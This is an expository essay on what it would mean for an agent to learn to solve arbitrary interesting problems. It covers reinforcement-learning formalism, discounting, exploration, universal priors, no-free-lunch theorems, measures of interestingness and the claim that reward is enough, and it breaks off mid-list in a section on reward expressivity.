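# Artificial general intelligence as a goal: what it would mean for an agent to learn to solve arbitrary interesting problems

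## The goal, and the model of an agent learning from reward

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a machine whose competence is not limited to a fixed set of tasks. Definitions differ on what such a machine must be able to do. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, gave one of the broadest when they wrote that the field "aims to create agents capable of learning to solve arbitrary interesting problems". They had in mind an agent that knows nothing about its environment at the start and eventually learns to behave optimally in it. It would learn chess by playing chess, and would learn Go, driving, lawn-mowing or any other task people might want to give it in the same way.

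This goal dates back to the proposal that gave the field its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people can describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted ten men to spend two months of 1956 working on machines that use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that the plan looks vastly overconfident in hindsight. For decades,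 most researchers worked on single domains instead.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected expert definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They illustrated this with chess under altered rules. Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) stated the aim more narrowly, as solving a wide range of problems that people generally think require human-level intelligence. The 2011 sentence is much more demanding because it doesn't use human intelligence as the standard.

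Proving or testing a claim about "arbitrary problems" requires exact definitions of a problem, a solution and an agent. The usual definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error from a numerical reward.

### The agent and its environment

At each time step, the agent chooses an action from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions are movements of its motors, the observations are camera images and other sensor data, and the reward might come from a human supervisor. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

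Two rules, the policy and the environment, determine everything that happens. The policy gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, for every possible history. The environment gives the next observation and reward, or their probabilities, from the history and the agent's latest action. In this theory, an agent is its policy, so two machines that would act alike after every history are the same agent, whatever goes on inside them. The agent and the environment are also separate, and affect each other only through actions, observations and rewards.

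Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game shows how an ordinary task fits the model. At each step, the player guesses whether two tossed coins will land with 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The guess is the action, and the fallen coins are the observation. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, more often than 0 or 2, so the best policy is always to guess 1. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.8, two heads come up 64% of the time, so always guessing 2 is better. The best policy can therefore differ between environments that look the same at the outset.

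The goal enters the model only through the reward. Legg and Hutter also considered building the goal into the agent, but then each agent would have just one goal. They considered explaining the goal in words too, but that presupposes that the agent already understands language. A reward avoids both problems. Animal trainers use the same method. A dog always works for the treat, but the trainer decides which trick earns it. One drawback, which Legg and Hutter also noted from the study of animals, is that an agent that scores badly may have failed to solve the task or may never have found out what the task was.

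### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

"Maximize reward" is still ambiguous, because rewards arrive at different times. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. Another explores for 80 steps, earning an average of 0.2 per step, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps, the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. Their totals are equal at step 640, and after 1,000 steps the second leads 936 to 900. Which agent did better depends on how much weight we give to later rewards.

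A discount function settles this by putting a weight γ_k on the reward r_k of each step k. The weights must have a finite sum. Writing Γ_t for the sum of all the weights from step t onwards, and E for the expected value, the value of a policy at step t is

V = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} r_{t+2} + … ]

Value depends on the policy, the environment and the history so far. Dividing by Γ_t makes it a weighted average of future rewards, so it stays between 0 and 1 at every step, and an agent that earns the same reward forever has that reward as its value. Without the division, value would shrink towards zero as the remaining weights ran out, making it impossible to compare an agent's early performance with its late performance.

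The most common choice is geometric discounting, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction γ of the step before. With γ = 0.99, the agent that explored for 80 steps has a value of 0.56 at the start, compared with 0.9 for the impatient agent. With γ = 0.999, its value rises to 0.94, which is higher than the impatient agent's.

A smaller example, simplified from a proof by Lattimore and Hutter, isolates the choice between a modest reward now and a better one later. An agent has two actions, up and down, and observes only its reward. Up always gives a reward of 1/2. The first h consecutive downs give 0, and every down after that gives 1. Going up before completing those h downs resets the count to zero.

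An agent that always goes up has value 1/2. An agent that always goes down gets reward 0 for h steps and 1 on every step after that, so its value is the share of the total discount weight that falls after the first h steps. Under geometric discounting, that share is γ^h. With γ = 0.9, always going down has value 0.53 when h = 6 and 0.48 when h = 7, so it is better than always going up only when h is at most 6. With γ = 0.99, it is better when h is at most 68.

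An agent's effective horizon is the number of steps ahead it has reason to consider because they hold nearly all of the remaining weight, with the exact share a matter of choice. At γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps hold 99% of the weight. A common rule of thumb, 1/(1−γ), gives a horizon of 10 steps, which hold about 65%. Legg and Hutter objected to any fixed horizon in a definition of general intelligence, because for every horizon some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

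With other discount functions, the horizon changes over time. If the weight on step k is 1/(k(k+1)), the remaining weight at step t is 1/t, and half of it lies within the next t steps. An agent with this discount function looks further ahead as it gets older, as people tend to. With equal weights up to a fixed final step, the agent looks less far ahead as it gets older. The table gives the number of steps that hold half of the remaining weight. In the up/down example, this is also the point at which waiting for the reward of 1 stops being worthwhile.

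| Discount function | At step 10 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 7 | 7 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Equal weights, ending at step 2,000 | 996 | 501 |

In each case, the weight on a given step stays the same no matter when the agent considers it. An agent that plans at step 10 to wait for a reward at step 50 therefore has no reason to change that plan at step 30 merely because time has passed.

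### Known and unknown environments

In a known environment, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value after any history. Such a policy always exists when the actions, observations and rewards are finite in number and the discount weights have a finite sum. A method called expectimax can find it or approximate it as closely as desired. Expectimax builds a tree of every possible future up to the effective horizon, then works backwards from the ends of the branches, averaging over the environment's possible responses and picking the best action wherever the agent has a choice.

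Reinforcement-learning theorists call this planning, and it is hard because of the computation it requires. Choosing between two actions at each of 44 steps gives about 18 trillion branches, even in a deterministic environment. Aslanides pointed out in *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to these agents, that perfect play at chess or Go would be trivial with unlimited computing power.

Unlimited computing power does not solve the problem of an unknown environment. In the up/down example with h = 6 and γ = 0.9, the only optimal course is to go down from the first step. If we add a second, barren environment, where going down always gives a reward of 0, the agent should instead go up from the first step there. It must choose before it has any evidence, so whatever it does, its value falls short of the best possible in at least one of the two environments. More computation cannot prevent this,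 because the environments differ in rewards that the agent has not yet seen.

As long as the agent goes up, it cannot tell the two environments apart, because both give a reward of 1/2 and the two histories are identical. To tell them apart, it must go down seven times in a row, six times to complete the run and once more to see whether the reward appears. If the reward does not appear, the agent has given up seven rewards of 1/2, and its value at the start was 0.24 when it could have been 0.5. This is the conflict between exploration, which means acting to find out more, and exploitation, which means acting on what one already knows. Exploration can also do more harm than losing a few rewards, because some environments contain traps, which are situations of low reward that no later action can escape.

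Acting at random now and then is a simple way to explore, but it works badly here. An agent that replaces one action in ten with a coin flip between up and down will go down on one step in twenty, and the chance that any given six steps are all down is about one in 64 million. Leike described the same weakness in DQN, the DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DQN reached 75% of a human tester's score on 29 of 49 games, but it explored by random actions and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must pass several obstacles before the first reward. This was a limit of random exploration, and by 2016 another group had scored points in the game by giving DQN a form of curiosity, though with a good deal of hand-built knowledge of the screen.

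Leike stated the general problem for an unknown environment in deliberately vague terms: given a class of environments, choose a policy that maximizes expected reward in any of them. This leaves open how to trade more reward in some environments against less in others. One way to settle this is to assign weights to the environments. Another is to use asymptotic optimality, which allows early mistakes and requires only that the agent's value approach the best possible value in the long run.

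### How much of the past matters

Most work on reinforcement learning avoids part of this difficulty by assuming that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the present observation, called the state, and the agent's action. Chess comes close, since a player who sees the board rarely needs to know how the pieces got there. Most Atari games qualify if the last four frames together count as one observation. The simplest case, called a bandit problem, has a single state. An example is a row of slot machines with fixed odds, where the player must still choose between the machine that has paid best so far and one that he has hardly tried.

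The assumption makes strong guarantees possible. Leike cites one for processes with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. The total reward the agent loses by not knowing the environment grows with the number of states and the number of steps between them, but only with the square root of time (up to logarithmic factors). The average loss per step therefore goes to zero.

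Real-world problems fit such models less well. A shopper in a supermarket, for example, cannot see which items are missing at home and has to remember the list. The up/down example is not a Markov decision process either, because the reward for going down depends on how many downs came just before, and the agent cannot see this count. If it could, the example would be a Markov decision process with h + 1 states.

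One can put any environment into a similar form by treating the entire history as the state. But the history grows with every step, so no state ever recurs, and methods that rely on visiting each state many times cannot learn. An agent meant to solve arbitrary problems must handle these general, history-based environments. Lattimore and Hutter wrote in 2011 that the balance between exploration and exploitation was well understood for bandits and finite Markov decision processes, but that nobody had a satisfactory definition of optimality for the general case.

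### Programs, complexity and mixtures of environments

The range of environments still needs some limit. Legg and Hutter pointed out that if every conceivable rule counts, most environments have no finite description and offer an agent little structure to learn from. The standard restriction is to computable environments, where a computer program can calculate the responses or their probabilities. These environments can include chance. For example, no program can predict a run of fair coin tosses, but a very short one can state that each side has probability 1/2. The restriction is weak, since there are infinitely many computable environments, with no upper limit on their complexity, and no known evidence shows that the physical universe is not computable.

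Because each of these environments has a program, theorists can rank them by simplicity. They first choose a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, as a reference. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on that machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical string of a trillion coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. Switching to another machine adds at most the length of a translation program, which is the same for every object. The choice of machine therefore matters less for complex objects than for simple ones, whose own programs may be much shorter than the translation program. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so practical methods have to approximate it.

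Simplicity matters because the same evidence always fits more than one explanation. Nearly everyone expects 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Preferring the simpler rule is called Occam's razor. A universal prior expresses this preference numerically by giving every computable environment a positive starting weight, usually one that halves with each extra bit of complexity. Both AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, and the score that he and Legg call universal intelligence use weights of this kind.

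An agent with such weights can use all the candidate environments at once by averaging their predictions, each in proportion to its weight. This average is called a Bayesian mixture. After every step, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose a player of the Two Coins Game gives weight 0.9 to fair coins and 0.1 to coins that land heads 80% of the time. Both coins then land heads three times in a row. This is nearly 17 times as likely with the biased coins as with fair ones, so the weight of the biased coins rises to 0.65, and the player should now guess 2. After only two such tosses, 1 would still have been the better guess. The method assumes realizability, which means that the true environment is among those with a positive weight.

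The coin player sees the coins whatever he guesses, so his guesses don't affect how much he learns, but in the up/down example the evidence depends on the agent's actions. Suppose an agent gives weight q to the environment where six downs unlock the reward and 1 − q to the barren one. With γ = 0.9, trying the six downs is worth more than always going up only if q is above about 0.89. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.07. If the unlocking rule takes ten more bits to write down than the barren one, its starting weight is about one in a thousand, and the test is worthwhile only for an agent with a discount factor of around 0.9999 or higher. A less patient agent goes up at every step, and its weights never change because everything it sees is consistent with both environments.

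Leike proved that, for any policy the agent follows, the mixture's estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, as long as the true environment has positive weight in the mixture. The agent that always goes up, for example, correctly expects 1/2. But the guarantee doesn't cover actions the agent never takes. If the unlocking environment is the real one, the agent will never find out that going down six times would have doubled its reward.

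## Which problems count as "arbitrary" and "interesting"

A universal prior gives more weight to simple environments than to complex ones. If every problem counted equally instead, no agent would be better than any other, although equal weighting might seem fairer for an agent meant to solve arbitrary problems.

### Why no agent can be good at everything

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrated this in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* with a daily bowl of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the days before. There are eight possible histories. A predictor must fix one of two guesses for each of seven situations (no past days, two possible first days and four possible pairs of days), so there are 128 possible predictors.

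The table compares two of these predictors, where 1 means tasty and 0 means not tasty. Both guess 1 on the first day. After that, one guesses the previous day's outcome and the other guesses the opposite.

| Actual sequence | Correct guesses when repeating | Correct guesses when switching |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 2 |
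| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The other 126 predictors also average 1.5. Each gets all three guesses right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in another three, and none right in the remaining one. This is because, whatever happened on earlier days, half of the histories still possible continue with 1 and half with 0, so every guess is right in half of them.

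Computer scientists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) reviews the ones he proved. The earliest, from 1996, concern supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. A year later, he and William Macready published a counterpart for search, in which a program tries one point after another to find the highest value of an unknown function. If all functions are equally likely and the program never tries a point twice, a method that climbs towards higher values finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that heads for lower values.

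All search methods tie on every measure of performance if and only if rearranging a function's values among the points never changes its probability, so they can tie even when some functions are more likely than others. Igel and Toussaint proved this result, which Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) cite in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*.

For example, Wolpert compared cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data and choosing whichever method predicts it best, with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the method that predicts it worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well on new cases. Wolpert weighted all problems equally to show that an algorithm's success depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on, and that better performance on some problems is offset by worse performance on the rest. He did not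 claim that all problems are equally likely in the real world.

One agent can outperform another when problems have unequal weights. Suppose the constant sequences 111 and 000 each have weight 1/4 and the other six three-bit sequences each have weight 1/12. The repeating predictor then averages 1.83 correct guesses and the switching predictor 1.17. If the alternating sequences 101 and 010 get the extra weight instead, the two scores swap. Building an agent for "arbitrary problems" therefore requires choosing how to weight the problems and justifying that choice.

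### The bias towards simplicity

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, defended a preference for simplicity. They pointed out that if all possible sequences of sky colors get equal weight, a green sky tomorrow is just as likely as a blue one, even after 1,000 years of blue skies. A simplicity prior avoids this because a program that switches from blue to green tomorrow needs 18 or 19 extra bits to single out one day among 365,000, unless the date is special in some way. Those extra bits divide the program's weight by several hundred thousand.

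Lattimore and Hutter then proved that algorithms no longer all tie under this prior. In their setting, the items are all the strings of n bits, each item has one of two labels, and the algorithm is given all but a fixed number of the labels. If n is large enough, some algorithm has an expected error rate below one half on the missing labels. The proof relies on one favourable case, in which all the given labels are 1 and the algorithm guesses 1 for the rest. The rule "always 1" is so simple that its weight stays above a fixed positive level as n grows, while the weight of each competing rule, which departs from 1 only on the missing items, shrinks towards zero. In every other case, the algorithm can do at least as well as chance. Lattimore and Hutter called this result "extremely weak", since the advantage over chance may be tiny.

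They proved a stronger guarantee for an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples. If the algorithm is given the labels of a small, randomly chosen share θ of n items, and the true rule has a Kolmogorov complexity of K bits, its error rate on the remaining items is at most about 2K/(nθ), leaving aside some constants. For a 1,000-bit rule and a million items, 10% of them labelled, that is about 2%. The guarantee depends on choosing the labelled items at random. Suppose the items are the 16 strings of four bits, the label is the first bit, and the algorithm is given only the eight strings that start with 0. The simplest consistent rule is then probably "always 0", which is wrong for all of the other eight. The algorithm is also incomputable, because Kolmogorov complexity is.

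The guarantee is empty for rules about as complex as the full list of labels. Lattimore and Hutter didn't count this as a loss, because such rules have no structure and they thought learning them was no more interesting than predicting coin flips. In this mathematical sense, a problem is interesting if it has a pattern that allows a much shorter description. Almost all possible problems are then uninteresting, since fewer than one string in 1,000, at any given length, has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

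A problem with a short description can still be hard. Everitt and his co-authors studied functions that are 1 at a single point, called the needle, and 0 everywhere else. With about a million points, such a function is very simple, because 20 bits are enough to specify where the needle is. But if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every search method needs about half a million tries on average, because finding a 0 gives no clue to where the 1 is. A simplicity prior gives these functions enough weight that the expected number of tries grows in proportion to the number of points for every method, even an incomputable one. The constant of proportion may be minuscule, so some methods could still be far better than others in practice. The up/down example from the previous section also has a short rule and is difficult for the same reason.

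### Whether the bias is justified or assumed

Wolpert replied that work like Lattimore and Hutter's "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior" and then shows that algorithms perform differently under it, which his theorems allow. He is right about the logic, since their proof starts from the prior, but this leaves open whether anything supports that prior.

Everitt and his co-authors argued that the simplicity bias comes from being neutral between programs instead of between functions. Suppose an unknown program generates the problem, and that program is chosen by feeding random coin flips into a universal machine. A given program then comes up 1,024 times as often as one ten bits longer. The argument only holds for a world that gets its programs in roughly this way.

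Hutter tried to derive Occam's razor in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009). He assumed that every computable universe exists, each generated by a program up to some enormous length, and that ours is a random one of those that fit our observations. Most of these programs are long, but many consist of a short program followed by bits that have no effect. The shorter the program, the more such endings it can have, so the simplest theory that fits the data is the most likely to predict correctly. The derivation replaces Occam's razor with two assumptions, a multiverse and a random location in it, that are at least as hard to establish.

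There is also empirical support. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the built-in biases of neural networks fit this structure. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports experiments with rules that assign 0 or 1 to every combination of seven binary inputs. Averaged over all such rules, any learner does no better than chance on inputs it has not seen. On the simpler rules, both a neural network and a learner restricted to simple hypotheses did better than chance. These results are good evidence about the problems people have already tried. Extending them to new problems assumes that the new problems will resemble the old ones, and David Hume's classic objection to inductive reasoning was that nobody can justify this assumption without relying on it.

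Equal weights are also an assumption, and a worse one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that they make both values of every unseen label equally likely regardless of the evidence, which rules out learning from the outset. They also cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who showed that anyone who takes the supposedly neutral position of treating all infinite binary sequences alike must be certain that the actual one is incomputable and contains 1s and 0s in equal proportion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject Wolpert's claim that all learning algorithms are equivalent. They keep the weaker claim, which needs no weights, that every fixed rule for drawing conclusions from data does badly in some situation where another rule does well.

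Computable environments can't all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights must have a finite sum. If the sum is 1, at most a million environments can have a weight of one in a million or more. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so nearly all long programs must have tiny weights. The weights must therefore decline with complexity in some way, but this doesn't determine how steeply they decline or which environments get the most weight.

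Much of this depends on the reference machine. Someone could build a machine on which "blue until tonight, then green" has a shorter program than "always blue". Sterkenburg (2026) stressed in *Solomonoff induction* that the complexities of a given sequence on two machines can differ by any amount, depending on the machines chosen. Lattimore and Hutter called their bias universal because it favours no kind of structured problem over another, but that is true only up to the choice of machine.

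Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why these methods succeed. A mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities because every candidate has a positive weight, regardless of which candidates have larger weights. If a candidate starts with weight w, the mixture's total loss exceeds that candidate's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where the loss on each prediction is the number of bits needed to encode the outcome. For a candidate with weight 2⁻²⁰, the excess is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence. A simplicity prior therefore keeps the excess small if the truth is simple, but nobody has proved that it is. This assumption is fairly mild, because the agent can still eventually learn to predict any computable pattern.

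### Why computable environments are the "largest interesting class"

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter called the computable environments, including those with randomness, the "largest interesting class". They based this on the Church–Turing thesis, an extension of it to physics, and an allowance for random noise.

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything people would intuitively regard as calculable. Nobody can prove it, because "intuitively calculable" has no exact definition, but every serious attempt to formalize the idea has led to the same class of functions. The thesis limits what an agent can work out by following rules, but not what the agent might encounter. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

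Lattimore and Hutter therefore also needed the physical version of the thesis, which holds that the universe itself is computable. This is a much bolder claim, and Sterkenburg calls it "hard to evaluate". One reason is that no finite set of observations could refute it, since a program can always reproduce a finite record by storing it. So an agent with a finite life can never prove that its environment lies outside the class. It might still predict badly in such an environment, because storing past observations doesn't help it predict new ones.

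Even with the allowance for noise, the class leaves out most conceivable coins. There are only as many programs as there are whole numbers, so almost every bias between 0 and 1 is a number that no program can calculate. In their paper on Occam's razor, Lattimore and Hutter suggested either denying that such numbers exist in nature or approximating them as closely as necessary. Approximation is enough for practical purposes. In the Two Coins Game, an error of one part in a billion in the coins' bias would barely affect the player's results.

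If these premises hold, the class contains every environment that an agent could actually meet. But it doesn't follow that every environment in the class is worth mastering. The class includes environments in which no action matters, and others whose rewards follow a patternless table of a billion entries. Such a table is finite and therefore computable, but Lattimore and Hutter dismissed this kind of problem as uninteresting in their other 2011 paper.

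No program can list exactly the computable environments, because no program can tell in general whether another program will always produce an answer. There is also no computable predictor that can learn every computable sequence. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that anyone who has a predictor's program can use it to write another program that always outputs whichever of two outcomes the predictor rates as less likely, or either one if it rates them equally. A later section explains how a similar method works against agents that act. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that the ideal method of prediction with universal priors is incomputable and so cannot guide a real agent, while different computable approximations to it may never come to agree.

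Smaller classes are easier to learn because the agent can assume more. The table compares three of them with the computable environments.

| Class of environments | What the agent can take for granted | A problem it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Its actions never change the odds | Chess, where each move changes the position |
| Finite Markov decision processes in which every state stays reachable | It sees the state, and no mistake is permanent | Mowing a lawn beside a pond that could swallow the mower |
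| Partially observed Markov decision processes with finitely many states | A hidden state of limited size determines the odds of what follows | Checking whether brackets match in texts of unlimited length |
| Computable environments | Some program calculates the probabilities | A coin whose bias no program can calculate |

The up/down example is partially observed because the count of downs is hidden. The bracket example requires a count with no upper limit. The mower is the most worrying omission, because an agent doing physical tasks can make many mistakes that it cannot undo.

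In *On More Realistic Environment Distributions for Defining, Evaluating and Developing Intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) proposed changing the weights given to environments instead of narrowing the class of environments. A simplicity prior gives extremely little weight to environments containing other competent agents. If describing one such agent takes 1,000 bits, including it multiplies the environment's weight by about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Yet animals and people developed their intelligence largely by dealing with one another. Their proposal starts with simple agents placed in environments together, makes the successful ones more common in the next round, and repeats this over many generations. The resulting Darwin–Wallace distribution favours environments populated by agents that have survived this competition. It fits social life much better than a simplicity prior, but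 calculating it would require simulating a vast evolutionary history, and the outcome depends on how that history begins.

### What makes a problem interesting

Having structure is a weak requirement. Multiplying two particular thousand-digit numbers is a structured problem, but few people would care about the answer. "Interesting" also has at least three narrower meanings.

The most natural criterion for an interesting problem is that somebody wants it solved. Lattimore and Hutter had this in mind when they wrote of any task people might conceivably want to give an agent. To apply this criterion, one would collect the tasks people ask for, weight them by how much people care, and judge the agent by its weighted results. Researchers already do something similar without writing down the weights. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route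 through a set of cities. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on it and have presumably produced algorithms suited to the versions that interest them, though not to every possible version.

This criterion goes wrong when people want something impossible. Predicting next week's lottery numbers would rank near the top, even though a fair draw has no pattern to learn. The criterion also misses problems whose value nobody has noticed yet.

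Jürgen Schmidhuber defined interest in terms of what the agent can learn, without reference to human wishes. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), he proposed rewarding an agent for compression progress, which works as follows:

1. The agent stores its history and encodes it in as few bits as it can.
2. It improves its encoding method by learning from that history.
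3. It encodes the same history again and receives an internal reward for the bits saved.
4. It chooses actions that it expects to lead to more savings.

Suppose a screen alternates between black and white for 1,000 steps. An agent that hasn't noticed the pattern might need 1,000 bits to record it, and one that has might need 30, so the discovery earns a reward of 970. Watching for another 1,000 steps earns almost nothing, because the agent already knows the rule. Random static earns nothing, because it takes 1,000 bits to record however long the agent studies it. The agent therefore loses interest in what it has mastered and in what it cannot learn.

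Compression progress fails as a measure of interest when an agent faces a safe with a million possible combinations. Each wrong combination leaves the door locked, which the agent can already predict perfectly. Trying combinations therefore brings no compression progress until the door opens, so the agent gives up, however valuable the contents are. Yet memorizing the speckles on a floor it crosses every day would count as progress for a long time.

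Schmidhuber's *PowerPlay* (2011) applies a related idea to inventing problems. It begins with a solver, which may be very limited, and a list of tasks that the solver can already do. It then repeats these steps:

1. Search through pairs consisting of a new task and a change to the solver, trying those that take the least computation first.
2. Check that the old solver fails at the new task.
3. Check that the changed solver succeeds at it and can still do every task on the list.
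4. Accept the first pair that passes, add the task to the list and start again.

Doing an old task faster can also count as a new task. The solver becomes steadily more general, and the checks prevent it from forgetting. But the search order favours whatever is easiest to add. Learning to answer "7" to a red square is a new task, and so is learning to answer "4" to a green one. Because the supply of such trivial tasks is endless, the solver might never get to a difficult theorem.

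Both of Schmidhuber's definitions depend on what the agent already knows, so the set of interesting problems changes whenever it learns something. This makes the definitions useful for deciding what an agent should practise next. They are less suitable as a standard for a finished general agent, since an agent that could already solve everything would find no problem interesting.

*OMNI* (2023) combines learnability with human taste. It describes interestingness and novelty as "challenging to explicitly define, let alone quantify", but suggests that language models may have learned them from human writing. The method first estimates which tasks an agent can currently make progress on. It then gives a language model a description of what the agent can already do and asks which of the remaining tasks would be interesting. The agent practises mainly on tasks that pass both tests. For example,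 if it has learned to pick up one cup, picking up two, three or four might each bring measurable progress, but the language model can reject these as repetitive and choose pouring tea instead.

*OMNI* selects from tasks that people have supplied, whereas in *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) language models also invent the tasks and write the code for the simulated environments. The whole archive of earlier tasks doesn't fit into a model's input, so the system first shows a model a small batch of related tasks and asks for a new one. It then retrieves the archived tasks most similar to the proposal and asks a model whether the new one is interesting by comparison, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile. This check relies on models often being better at judging an idea than at producing one. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) adapted the approach to testing in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation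 Model Self-Exploration*, where one language model invents new kinds of tasks to find out what another can and cannot do.

A model that learns from human writing which problems are interesting is limited by that writing, and it can misclassify patient work as mere repetition. In the 1850s and 1860s, Gregor Mendel spent years crossing pea plants and sorting their seeds. In one experiment he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of nearly three to one that became a foundation of genetics. Other biologists largely ignored his results until 1900. Little of what people had written by 1865 would have led a model trained on it to recommend counting more peas.

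## Whether every goal can be stated as a reward

However people decide which problems are interesting, they can pose them to a reinforcement-learning agent only through its reward. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, conjectured in 2004 that this is no limitation, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one number that the agent receives at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines this reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

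### The claim that reward is enough

Sutton also helped to develop a bolder claim, which Silver, Singh and colleagues made in *Reward is enough* (2021). Under the reward hypothesis, some reward can express any given goal. The bolder claim is that pursuing a single reward in a rich enough environment produces perception, memory, language, social skills and the other abilities that people call intelligence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

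1. In an environment as complex as the natural world, an agent needs many different abilities to earn a high reward.
2. This is true of a wide range of rewards, including very simple ones.
3. A powerful enough agent can learn those abilities by trial and error.
4. Therefore, a powerful enough agent with one reward in one rich environment would become generally intelligent.

A squirrel that wants only to avoid hunger must recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. For the second premise, Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect the most pebbles, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and found a company. Their main evidence for the third premise was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose only reward was 1 for a win or −1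 for a loss at the end of each game. In Go, it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. The same method also mastered chess.

The first premise is most convincing when "high" means close to the maximum. An agent can get a steady supply of pebbles just by walking along one beach with a bucket, and, as in the up/down example, it can settle for a modest reward without ever discovering a better one. A rich environment makes many abilities useful, but a learner may still fail to acquire them. Silver and colleagues called the third premise a conjecture and gave no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need.

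Samuel Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, objected that Silver and colleagues had discussed a handful of abilities and then generalized to all of them. He proposed testing the claim on an ability that human researchers have, designing reinforcement-learning agents. An environment could ask an agent to write the code for a new agent and then reward it according to how good the new agent is. But this requires a measure of how good an agent is, which they didn't provide. The best-known candidate, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, is incomputable, although approximations exist. Alexander took no position on whether machines could learn this skill, so his objection shows a gap in the argument but doesn't refute its conclusion.

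He also rejected evolution as proof that reward is enough. Natural selection removes unsuited organisms but doesn't reward organisms for their behaviour, and it is unclear what such a reward would measure. For example, an animal with 20 weak offspring could be more or less fit than one with three strong offspring, depending on what happens to their descendants.

Silver and colleagues argued that the main alternatives to reward are insufficient, because learning to predict gives an agent no rule for choosing actions and imitating people limits it largely to what people already do. However, Wyeth and Hutter noted in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers of the most advanced AI systems now do most of the initial training by teaching them to predict the next piece of text, though reinforcement learning also plays an important role. Reward is therefore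 not the only source of these systems' abilities, but this doesn't contradict the claim that it could be enough.

Even if the claim is true, the resulting agent might not be the one that Lattimore and Hutter wanted. A pebble-collecting agent solves whatever problems it must to collect more pebbles, but an agent for arbitrary problems must solve whatever problem people give it. People must therefore be able to express that problem as a reward.

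### Tasks that no state-based reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this question in finite Markov decision processes. In their setting, Alice has a task in mind, and Bob maximizes whatever reward she gives him. Her reward can depend on the current state, Bob's action and the state that follows, but not on anything earlier. They considered three ways in which Alice might define her task:

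- **A set of acceptable policies.** All the acceptable policies must have the same value, and every other policy must have a lower one.
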